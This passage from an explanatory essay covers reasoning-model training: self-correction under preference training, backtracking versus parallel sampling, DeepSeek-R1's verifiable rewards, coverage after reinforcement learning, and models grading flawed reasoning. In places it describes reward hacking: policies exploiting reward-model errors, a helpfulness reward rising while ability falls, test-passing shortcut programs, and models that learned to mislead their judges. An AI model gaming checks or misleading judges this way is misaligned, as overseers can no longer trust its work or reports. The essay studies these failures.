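Even if raters prefer flawless answers to repaired ones, preference training would not necessarily teach a model to leave its mistakes alone. Once a model has written a mistake, it can only repair it or leave it. If all repaired answers earn one reward and all unrepaired ones another, training multiplies the odds of a repair by $e^{(r_{\text{repaired}} - r_{\text{unrepaired}})/\beta}$, which does not depend on the reward for a flawless answer.

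Preference training makes a model less likely to correct its mistakes only if raters prefer answers that leave a mistake uncorrected to answers that correct it. This could happen if raters overlook the mistake and find the correction untidy or unconfident. If they prefer flawless answers to corrected ones, the model becomes less likely to make mistakes, but not less likely to correct them.

Suppose a model repairs 20% of its mistakes before preference training, and $\beta = 0.5$. If raters notice the mistakes and prefer the repaired answer 90% of the time, the trained model will repair 95% of them. If raters miss the mistakes and prefer the tidier, wrong answer 60% of the time, it will repair only 10%. The polished-answer explanation therefore depends on the raters' blind spots as well as their taste for tidy answers.

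The demonstrations can limit how much even attentive raters improve the model's self-correction. If the model initially corrects only 0.1% of its mistakes, these raters will raise that to just 7.5%. In practice the increase could be smaller, because the raters would have almost no corrected answers to choose.

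## Linear reasoning compared with exploratory search

A model reasons linearly when it goes from question to answer in a single sequence of steps without revisiting any of them. In exploratory search, it tries alternatives, abandons those that fail and returns to earlier steps. It can search within a single answer (backtracking) or write several independent answers and choose among them (parallel sampling). Search usually uses more computing than linear reasoning, so it is more useful to compare how many problems each solves with the same amount of computing.

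### A problem with ten steps

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single run without retries succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the model notices every error and retries the faulty step once, each step succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, and the run succeeds about 90% of the time. Four independent runs without retries, with a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, succeed with probability $1 - (1 - 0.35)^4$, or about 82%.

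| Procedure | Chance of success | Steps attempted |
|---|---|---|
| One straight run | 35% | 10 |
| Retry once, noticing every error | 90% | about 11 |
| Retry once, noticing half the errors | 57% | about 10.5 |
| Four straight runs and a perfect checker | 82% | 40 |

Backtracking takes little compute here because it repairs only the faulty step, while each parallel run starts from the beginning. Its advantage grows with the length of the problem. With twenty steps, four parallel runs succeed 40% of the time, and the model that detects all its errors succeeds 82% of the time. But a model with a self-correction blind spot loses much of this advantage. On the ten-step problem, it would have to detect about 89% of its errors to match the four parallel runs. With enough hardware, parallel runs can also all finish in the time of one.

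None of these procedures helps if the solution needs an idea that the model never proposes. Retrying also helps little when the misconception that caused the first error causes it again. Search can correct mistakes that vary between attempts, much as averaging over raters reduces label noise, but it does not correct systematic ones.

### Coverage

Coverage, or pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and average this quantity over all problems:

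$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct answers among ten, pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. In practice, coverage helps a user only if there is a way to identify the correct answer.

Two models with the same single-attempt accuracy can have very different coverage, the share of problems they solve at least once in several attempts. With four attempts per problem, a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a coverage (pass@4) of 94%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a coverage of 50%. Training can therefore make a model's first answer more accurate while reducing the share of problems it can solve in many attempts.

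On easy problems, extra attempts may add little once a model solves most of them in a single attempt. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of school mathematics problems per attempt, and the Think version solved 93%. With 16 attempts, both solved 94–97%.

### Backtracking or many attempts

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of search directly in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by training small models from scratch on two games. One was CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The other was Sudoku, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in at the start.

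Qin and colleagues compared two models trained on puzzles that a program had solved by depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails and then goes back to the last choice. One model learned from the full record of each search, including wrong turns, and the other from only the successful line. They tested both on 200 new puzzles with the same amount of compute. The first model wrote one long search for each puzzle, while the second wrote many short answers and passed if any of them was right.

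The model trained on clean solutions consistently outperformed the backtracking model on CountDown but did consistently worse on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to search depth, since a Sudoku solution takes many more moves. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which restarting becomes more wasteful as the problem gets longer.

The quality of the search records also mattered. The program solved only 57% of the CountDown puzzles, and the backtracking model copied its inefficient search order. Increasing the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. The model trained on clean solutions found better routes of its own and needed no more than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. The backtracking model roughly caught up with it on CountDown when Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the search records, which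 made the backtracking model do more of the work without writing it down.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers then changed how the two models compared. The backtracking model learned new ways to search and solved nearly 70% of CountDown puzzles at the largest budget, more than the program it had learned from. The other model became much better on its first attempt, solving a little over 40%, but additional attempts helped it far less than before.

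These results complicate the explanation that polished training answers weaken reasoning. The clean CountDown solutions were polished, in that all the failed attempts had been removed, and training on them initially produced the better model. Their drawback appeared later, when further training improved the model's first answer but made its answers less varied. The models were tiny, though, and in both games a program can check an answer with very little computation, which favours parallel attempts.

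On some problems, one long attempt works much better than many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (2025) found that one long chain of thought used computing far more efficiently on graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path links two points in a network. Once the chain was long enough, extra length helped less and extra attempts became the better use of computing.

A model can also finish an answer, read it and try again. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared this with independent attempts on competition mathematics and programming. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better. Combining the retries with the same vote or tests, or with an ideal judge, did not close the gap. Longer prompts were not the cause, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini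 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 63%.

The most likely explanation is that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. Their later attempts contained less reasoning and were more alike. On one competition problem, Qwen3-14B repeated an argument almost word for word and again answered 147, when the correct answer was 735. On the mathematics problems, simply asking models to answer again worked better than asking them to look for faults in the previous answer. This evidence is mostly correlational, but it suggests that models should sometimes retry a problem without seeing their failed answer.

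For ordinary programming tasks, the choice may matter less. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without long reasoning to one attempt with it. On one benchmark, accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the eight attempts used less than half the time and energy. On another, the single reasoned attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times as fast. On a third, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate with similar resource use.

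### Choices that training data leave unexplained

A clean solution shows which route worked but often omits why the solver chose it. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested whether this omission makes models commit to a route too early. Their simplest task defined variables in terms of one another, with two branches leading from a starting value. Only one branch reached the variable in the question, and each training solution started on that branch without explaining why.

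As fine-tuning continued, first-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@$k$ for large $k$ rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident in whichever branch they chose, even when it was wrong. When the researchers added a line to each training solution stating which variables the target depended on, and therefore which branch to take, pass@$k$ no longer fell, and pass@32 stayed at 99% or above from the second pass through the data onwards. Training on solutions that worked backwards from the target, and so involved no blind choice, also prevented the fall.

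How the examples were organised also mattered for school mathematics. Two training sets each had half their solutions in words and half in computer code. Models lost coverage when each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, but largely kept it when each problem appeared with both. The total variety was the same, so the models that lost coverage had evidently learned to associate irrelevant features of a problem with one method.

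Nguyen and colleagues then examined small models trained on a mix of direct answers and DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces. The first word of the reasoning often determined which style followed. Starting with "Okay" usually led to checking and backtracking, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. On standard mathematics benchmarks, changing the opening shifted accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

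The effect was larger on arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, where an opening that triggered backtracking improved performance by up to 60%. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one model carried a digit wrongly in its usual short solution and got 116. When its response opened with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, checked the sum and reached the correct answer, 146.

Backtracking made answers worse on questions about capital cities. Another model immediately named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The". When its response began with "Okay", it also recalled Athens, but then backtracked and settled on Thessaloniki. These models could reason in either style, but were poor at choosing the one that suited the question.

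Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage by making their fine-tuned models start each answer with one of the eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random. This generally worked better than raising the randomness of the whole answer, which also introduced more errors. The training had therefore made some of the alternative methods less likely to appear without removing them.

### Exploring without a fixed goal

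Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, studied *Little Alchemy 2*, a game that, unlike a puzzle, has no single answer that ends the search. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover new elements. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

Each model had 500 trials. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177 elements on average, GPT-4o 35, and two Llama 3.1 models 25 and 9. The 29,493 people discovered an average of 42 within their first 500 trials, but the dataset contains only about 159 trials per person because most people stopped early. These totals therefore understate how efficiently people explored compared with the models, and o1's lead over people is smaller when measured per trial.

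Pan and colleagues distinguished between choosing an element because the player has rarely tried it and choosing it because it is likely to open up many further combinations. "Human", for instance, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People and o1 chose for both reasons, while the other models gave almost no weight to how many combinations an element might open up. Raising the randomness of those models' choices made them try more new combinations, but most produced nothing.

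The title's claim that models "think too fast" is based on the activations of the larger Llama model. Information about how often the model had tried an element appeared in layer 2, and information about the element's future usefulness appeared in layer 72. The model's choices were most closely linked to activations in layer 1, which suggests it had largely made its choice before the more useful information was available. Such correlations can't establish when a model decides. The researchers tried to test the role of the early activations by switching off the feature most closely linked to them, but the model then produced mostly invalid moves.

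The success of o1 shows that not all language models had this weakness, even in 2024. But o1 may have learned more about the game from its pretraining text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its reasoning training.

### Do people search more than models?

The Decoder reported in 2025 that models tend to reason in long, linear chains while people switch strategies more flexibly. Its article covered the first version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which compared 171,485 model traces with only 54 from people thinking aloud. The revised version has 1,346 human traces and supports only part of The Decoder's account.

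For the direct comparison, people and 15 open models solved the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 scored each trace on 28 features of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (present), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| Choosing a strategy | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Awareness of one's own knowledge and limits | 0.86 | 0.80 |
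| Awareness of the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Models reasoned more sequentially than people, but they also scored higher on backtracking and choosing a strategy. People may leave well-practised steps unsaid, so some of the difference could come from comparing speech with written text. The revised results don't support a general claim that people explore more.

Models and people differed more clearly on problems without a definite answer. Models checked their steps and progress much less on these than on well-defined problems, while people checked at about the same rate on both. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work from training on questions with verifiable answers. If so, models' search may be weakest on the questions where developers rely most on human approval.

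Li and colleagues also gave models instructions based on the order of steps in successful traces. Accuracy on open-ended problems rose by 9.7 percentage points for the strongest models. Part of this gain may have come from the models answering more like Claude, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers that a GPT-4.1 judge used for questions without a known answer.

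Written traces can also omit search inside a model, so even a short answer can follow a search that the reader never sees. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model with an unusual architecture that repeatedly processes its internal activations before writing anything. They decoded its preferred answer after each round on 260 multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, it settled on one answer and later switched to another. When asked what starfish are, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch, although easier questions or other differences could explain some of that.

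### Searching in the same order every time

A model can search thoroughly and still return the same answer on every attempt. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open models logic puzzles with two to six valid solutions and told them that any would do. On symbolic puzzles with six solutions, each model's most frequent answer made up 54–73% of its valid answers, compared with about 26% if the models had chosen evenly. Any two models had the same most frequent answer on 63–91% of the symbolic puzzles.

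The models could still find the other solutions. On the six-solution puzzles, the solutions they chose least often made up 4–10% of the answers. When extra clues left only one of these solutions valid, the three main models found it 95–100% of the time. The clues also made the puzzles easier, but changing the order of the information led the models to other solutions without any added clues.

Hou and Tang could often predict which solution the models favoured by assuming a search that first fills the position with the fewest remaining options, tries values in the order the puzzle lists them and stops at the first solution. They fixed these predictions before testing new puzzles. Where this search and a search in name order predicted different answers, this one matched the models' answers 26 to 45 percentage points more often. These results don't show that the models actually run such a search,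 and many of their choices didn't follow it.

Shuffling the puzzle's presentation spread the answers over more of the valid solutions, while asking the model to choose at random had almost no effect. But the right remedy depended on the task. When scheduling meetings, most of the models preferred the earliest time, and shuffling the calendar entries made no difference.

These defaults don't simply reproduce human habits. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave similar puzzles to 521 people and three leading models. On a scale from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (all solutions equally often), people averaged 0.82 and the models 0.29 to 0.48. The models' choices were also more like one another's than like people's. Because the study compared variety across many people with variety within each model, it doesn't show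 that one person would vary more than a model over repeated attempts. Letting the models reason more did not consistently increase their variety.

Raters could still have rewarded a habit they don't share. Hou and Tang tested one Olmo model at several points in its training to look for when the defaults arose. The model already strongly favoured particular solutions after supervised fine-tuning. This preference was stronger after direct preference optimisation, but the standard instructions given to the model had also changed. With those instructions held fixed, the effect of preference training was unclear.

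### Procedure and approval

Linear reasoning is a way of reaching an answer, while a bias shared by raters affects which answers they approve. Either can occur without the other. A model may reason linearly to an answer free of that bias, or search through many possibilities and choose the one that fits the bias best.

A checker's errors can make an exploratory search choose a wrong answer. In the ten-step example, suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 30% of wrong ones. Human judges accepted wrong programs at about that rate in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, before the model was further trained. If the model submits the first answer that passes, four attempts succeed 61% of the time, compared with 82% with a perfect checker. Even unlimited attempts would succeed only 64% of the time, because the search often stops at a wrong answer. If a shared misconception makes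 the checker reject the right answer, more searching cannot help.

Some evidence also links linear reasoning to polished answers in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' training solutions contained unexplained choices, which made models commit to one route. But those solutions came from the researchers, not from raters' preferences. None of these studies tested the role of approval, which would require raters to compare equally correct linear and exploratory answers and developers to then train models on the raters' choices.

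Linear reasoning is sometimes appropriate. If each of ten steps is right 99.5% of the time, working through them without backtracking succeeds 95% of the time, so perfect search could add at most 5 percentage points. For a routine calculation or a fact the model recalls reliably, a direct answer takes less compute and gives the model fewer chances to abandon a correct result. Search is worth the extra compute when early choices are uncertain, the model can detect when a line of reasoning has failed, and at least one alternative works.

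## Rewarding answers that can be checked

In preference training, an answer earns a high reward if a rater would probably choose it. For some questions, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need a rater. A mathematics problem may have a known result, and a programming task may come with unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare its output with the right one. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. Flattery, length and a confident tone can't raise it unless they help the answer pass.

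### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an experiment in training a model to reason without human examples of reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 was the version meant for the public.

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model tried, since people often leave out the steps where they reflect and check. Training ran for 10,400 steps.

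1. The training program picked 32 questions with checkable answers, from subjects such as mathematics, programming, science and logic.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer in a marked place.
3. A program gave each answer one reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for following the format.
4. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question, then adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely.

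Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for these questions because they had found that a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors during long training.

The comparison in step 4 gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation. Each answer in a group of $G$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has eight answers, all in the right format, and two are correct. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, within a limit on how far one update can go.

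If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time would get all eight wrong in 92% of groups.

This update also rewards self-correction. An answer that contains a mistake but later corrects it gets the same +1.73 as one with no mistakes, while an answer with an uncorrected mistake gets −0.58. The model can therefore learn to correct its mistakes even if raters would not like reading the corrections.

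### More checking, and where it came from

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew much longer and contained more backtracking and attempts at alternative methods. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Some of that increase may reflect the longer answers.

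The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about that point, so the higher limit may have contributed to the increase.

R1-Zero had no human demonstrations during tuning, but its pretraining text contained plenty of reasoning, including a lot of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Essential AI's tests also found that untuned models had some ability to correct errors. The rewards may therefore have made existing habits more common rather than created new ones.

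### Human preferences in the released model

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek reintroduced human preferences at several stages to make R1 more pleasant to use.

Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the friendlier, first-person style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

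DeepSeek then trained the model on checkable questions, with an added reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward slightly reduced programming performance. After another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a last stage of reinforcement learning combined rewards for checkable answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, provided the judgements for the helpfulness model by comparing 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to limit length bias.

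The table shows scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

| | AIME | CNMO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 24.7% |
| Base model fine-tuned on rewritten reasoning | 59.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable questions | 74.0% | 73.9% | 55.8% |
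| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 77.3% | 62.1% |
| Released R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 87.6% |

The last stage, the only one with preference rewards, hardly changed the mathematics scores but raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. R1-Zero still did better than the released model on the Chinese olympiad.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. This is another case of a learned reward becoming less reliable as a model is optimised against it.

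### Learning without human examples

Researchers had already stopped using human examples to train programs for the board game Go. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert moves. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself, with the rules determining the winner. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

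Language models can't start from nothing in the same way. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go. A model writing random tokens would almost never solve a problem, so it would almost never earn a reward. Training therefore has to begin with a pretrained model, which brings in habits learned from human text.

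People also normally choose the practice problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead had one model both write programming puzzles and solve them. For example, the model might have to predict a program's output or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program shows whether the solution is right. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model always or never solves it. If it succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75. This encourages puzzles that are hard but possible.

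Zhao and colleagues reported that the resulting model outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems in mathematics and programming. The method still relies on a pretrained model and only works for problems that a computer can check.

### New reasoning, or more reliable reasoning

If training with verifiable rewards only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the model may remain limited to what it learned in pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested this by measuring coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, before and after such training. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

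| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 updates | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 updates | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 updates | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was far more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with pictures. In one comparison on the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved only 19 of those 23. But a model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, given many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training with verifiable rewards makes models more efficient but gives them no fundamentally new ways to reason.

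In theory, coverage should not fall, because in the ideal solution for $\pi^*$, training with a reward of 1 or 0 makes correct answers more likely on every problem the base model can sometimes solve. But a real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that favours one method on common problems can make another method less likely on the rare problems that need it. If no sampled answer to a rare problem is correct, that problem provides no reward to counteract this.

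A model given many attempts may reach some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would "solve" 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for that competition. They read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, although the sample is tiny. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

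*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raised the same objection using a stricter measure, which counted an attempt as correct only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. By this measure, a trained model outperformed its base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. The result depends on how well a language model can judge reasoning.

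Other replies suggest that the training was too short or used the wrong problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, but its coverage did not improve on some mathematics benchmarks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems and found that coverage improved when the training problems were slightly too hard for the model to solve reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

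A calculation shows why the choice of problems could matter. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the problem about six times in a million attempts, so it would almost always fail even with 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. This would look like a new ability, even though the base model could already get each step right some of the time.

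The evidence therefore supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for the training runs they studied, but it doesn't establish a general limit. Their largest models had 32 billion parameters, and their own run lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's.

### Errors that a checker misses

An automatic check can have blind spots too. Suppose two of eight programs are correct and a third is wrong but passes the tests. All three get an advantage of +1.29, so the update favours the faulty program as much as the correct ones. If a shortcut passes the tests and is easier to find than a real solution, it may become the model's usual method. This may have happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where passing the two easiest tests earned the reward.

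Writing better tests is hard. DeepSeek collected more than 7,000 competition problems that had no public tests and had an older model write programs to generate tests for them. DeepSeek then discarded tests that rejected correct human solutions and, from the rest, chose tests that caught errors in wrong ones. The resulting tests should be good at catching mistakes that programmers have made before, but they may miss new kinds.

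A checker that tests only the final answer also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with four to eight options. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and in a typical group each lucky guess gets the same +1.73 as a sound argument would. These lucky guesses are label noise, which tends to average out over many questions. A flawed method that usually gives the right answer is more harmful because the checker rewards it consistently.

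### Solving problems and grading them

Models that have learned to produce right answers may not be good at judging the reasoning behind them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with mathematics solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They made the faults in four ways:

- removing a fact from the problem, so that the solution relies on an invented one
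- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, following instructions and six examples. A grade of 3 meant no flaws, so any lower grade counted as noticing the fault. The models also graded sound solutions and solutions with wrong answers, and solved the original problems themselves. Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 people.

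| | Solving the problem | Grading sound solutions | Grading bad reasoning with a wrong answer | Grading bad reasoning with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Models | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 25.2–83.4% |

People were 6.3 points less accurate at grading bad reasoning that reached a right answer than at solving problems. Sun and colleagues call this difference the production–evaluation gap, and it was much larger for most of the models. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score in the last column, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, above people.

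In one of the circular solutions, a student had to find how many of a boy's 60 toy vehicles were trucks, given that he had twice as many cars as trucks. The student appealed to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that the answer was 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave full marks, crediting the student with an equation that wasn't in the solution.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct final answer was causing four open models to accept flawed solutions. They took solutions the models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models changed their verdict in 50.5–87.3% of cases. Copying the activations for the wrong answer into the model while it read the original solution had a similar effect. The models had evidently been treating a correct answer as a sign of sound reasoning.

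The comparison with people is limited. People graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. Whether a missing step makes a solution flawed is partly a matter of convention, and people were also close to chance on those cases. But neither point explains why changing only the answer so often changed a model's verdict.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from training that rewards final answers, though they did not test this by comparing models with different training. Process reward models, which developers train to judge individual steps, failed in similar ways. If a language model with this weakness judges responses for preference training, it will tend to approve bad reasoning when the answer is right.

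### Tasks without a check

For many tasks, a program can't check the answer against a known result. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness was hard to determine. For tasks such as writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

Proofs have since become easier to check automatically. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step, so a faulty argument with a true conclusion fails, whereas it would pass a check of the final answer alone. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, because the computer checks only whether the proof establishes the statement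 it is given.

### Unexpected results in mathematics

If models could only repeat what experts already believed, they would be unlikely to refute a famous conjecture. In 2026 they refuted several.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$: at most a constant times $n^{1+\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, mathematicians had made little progress since 1984, when three of them proved an upper limit of order $n^{4/3}$. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

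Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the model used known mathematical tools but apparently applied them to this problem for the first time. The result fits the idea that a model can reach an unexpected conclusion by combining methods already in its pretraining text.

In July an AI model helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which states that if a function built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. The counterexample is a function of three variables that can be reversed near every point but has no inverse overall, because it sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same place.

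The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It can be checked with a short calculation, but a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. For a function of this kind, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, and a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the original announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the function.

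Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. According to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous in mathematics, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

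Some of the proofs also surprised specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique from ergodic theory that he had used in geometry. The same technique appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as they could be. Tim Santens had thought of another result as "complete science fiction".

These successes show that models can reach conclusions that experts don't expect, at least where a proof can show that those conclusions are correct. They are weaker evidence about subjects in which a correct but unpopular answer has no proof. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's model made progress on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given.

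The results also can't be credited to verifiable rewards alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published detailed accounts of how they trained these models. Better pretraining, feedback from human experts and more search while answering could all have contributed. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders know little about how the model found the rest.

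## Training signals for questions without a checker

No program can check whether career advice is sound or a summary is fair. For questions like these, developers usually rely on human judgement, with its biases. Researchers have also tried training on labels that are consistent with one another, rewarding results that change the model's beliefs, and giving raters more information before they judge.

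### Labels that predict one another

A base model has read far more than any rater, so it may be able to tell good answers from bad ones without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to draw out this ability with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier study of models that learned to mislead their judges.) The model labels a set of claims as true or false, and developers then fine-tune it on its own labels. ICM searches for the labels with the highest score:

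$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $D$ is the whole labelled set. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model could guess each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts each pair of contradictory labels twice, once in each order. The weight $\alpha$ normally starts at 50.

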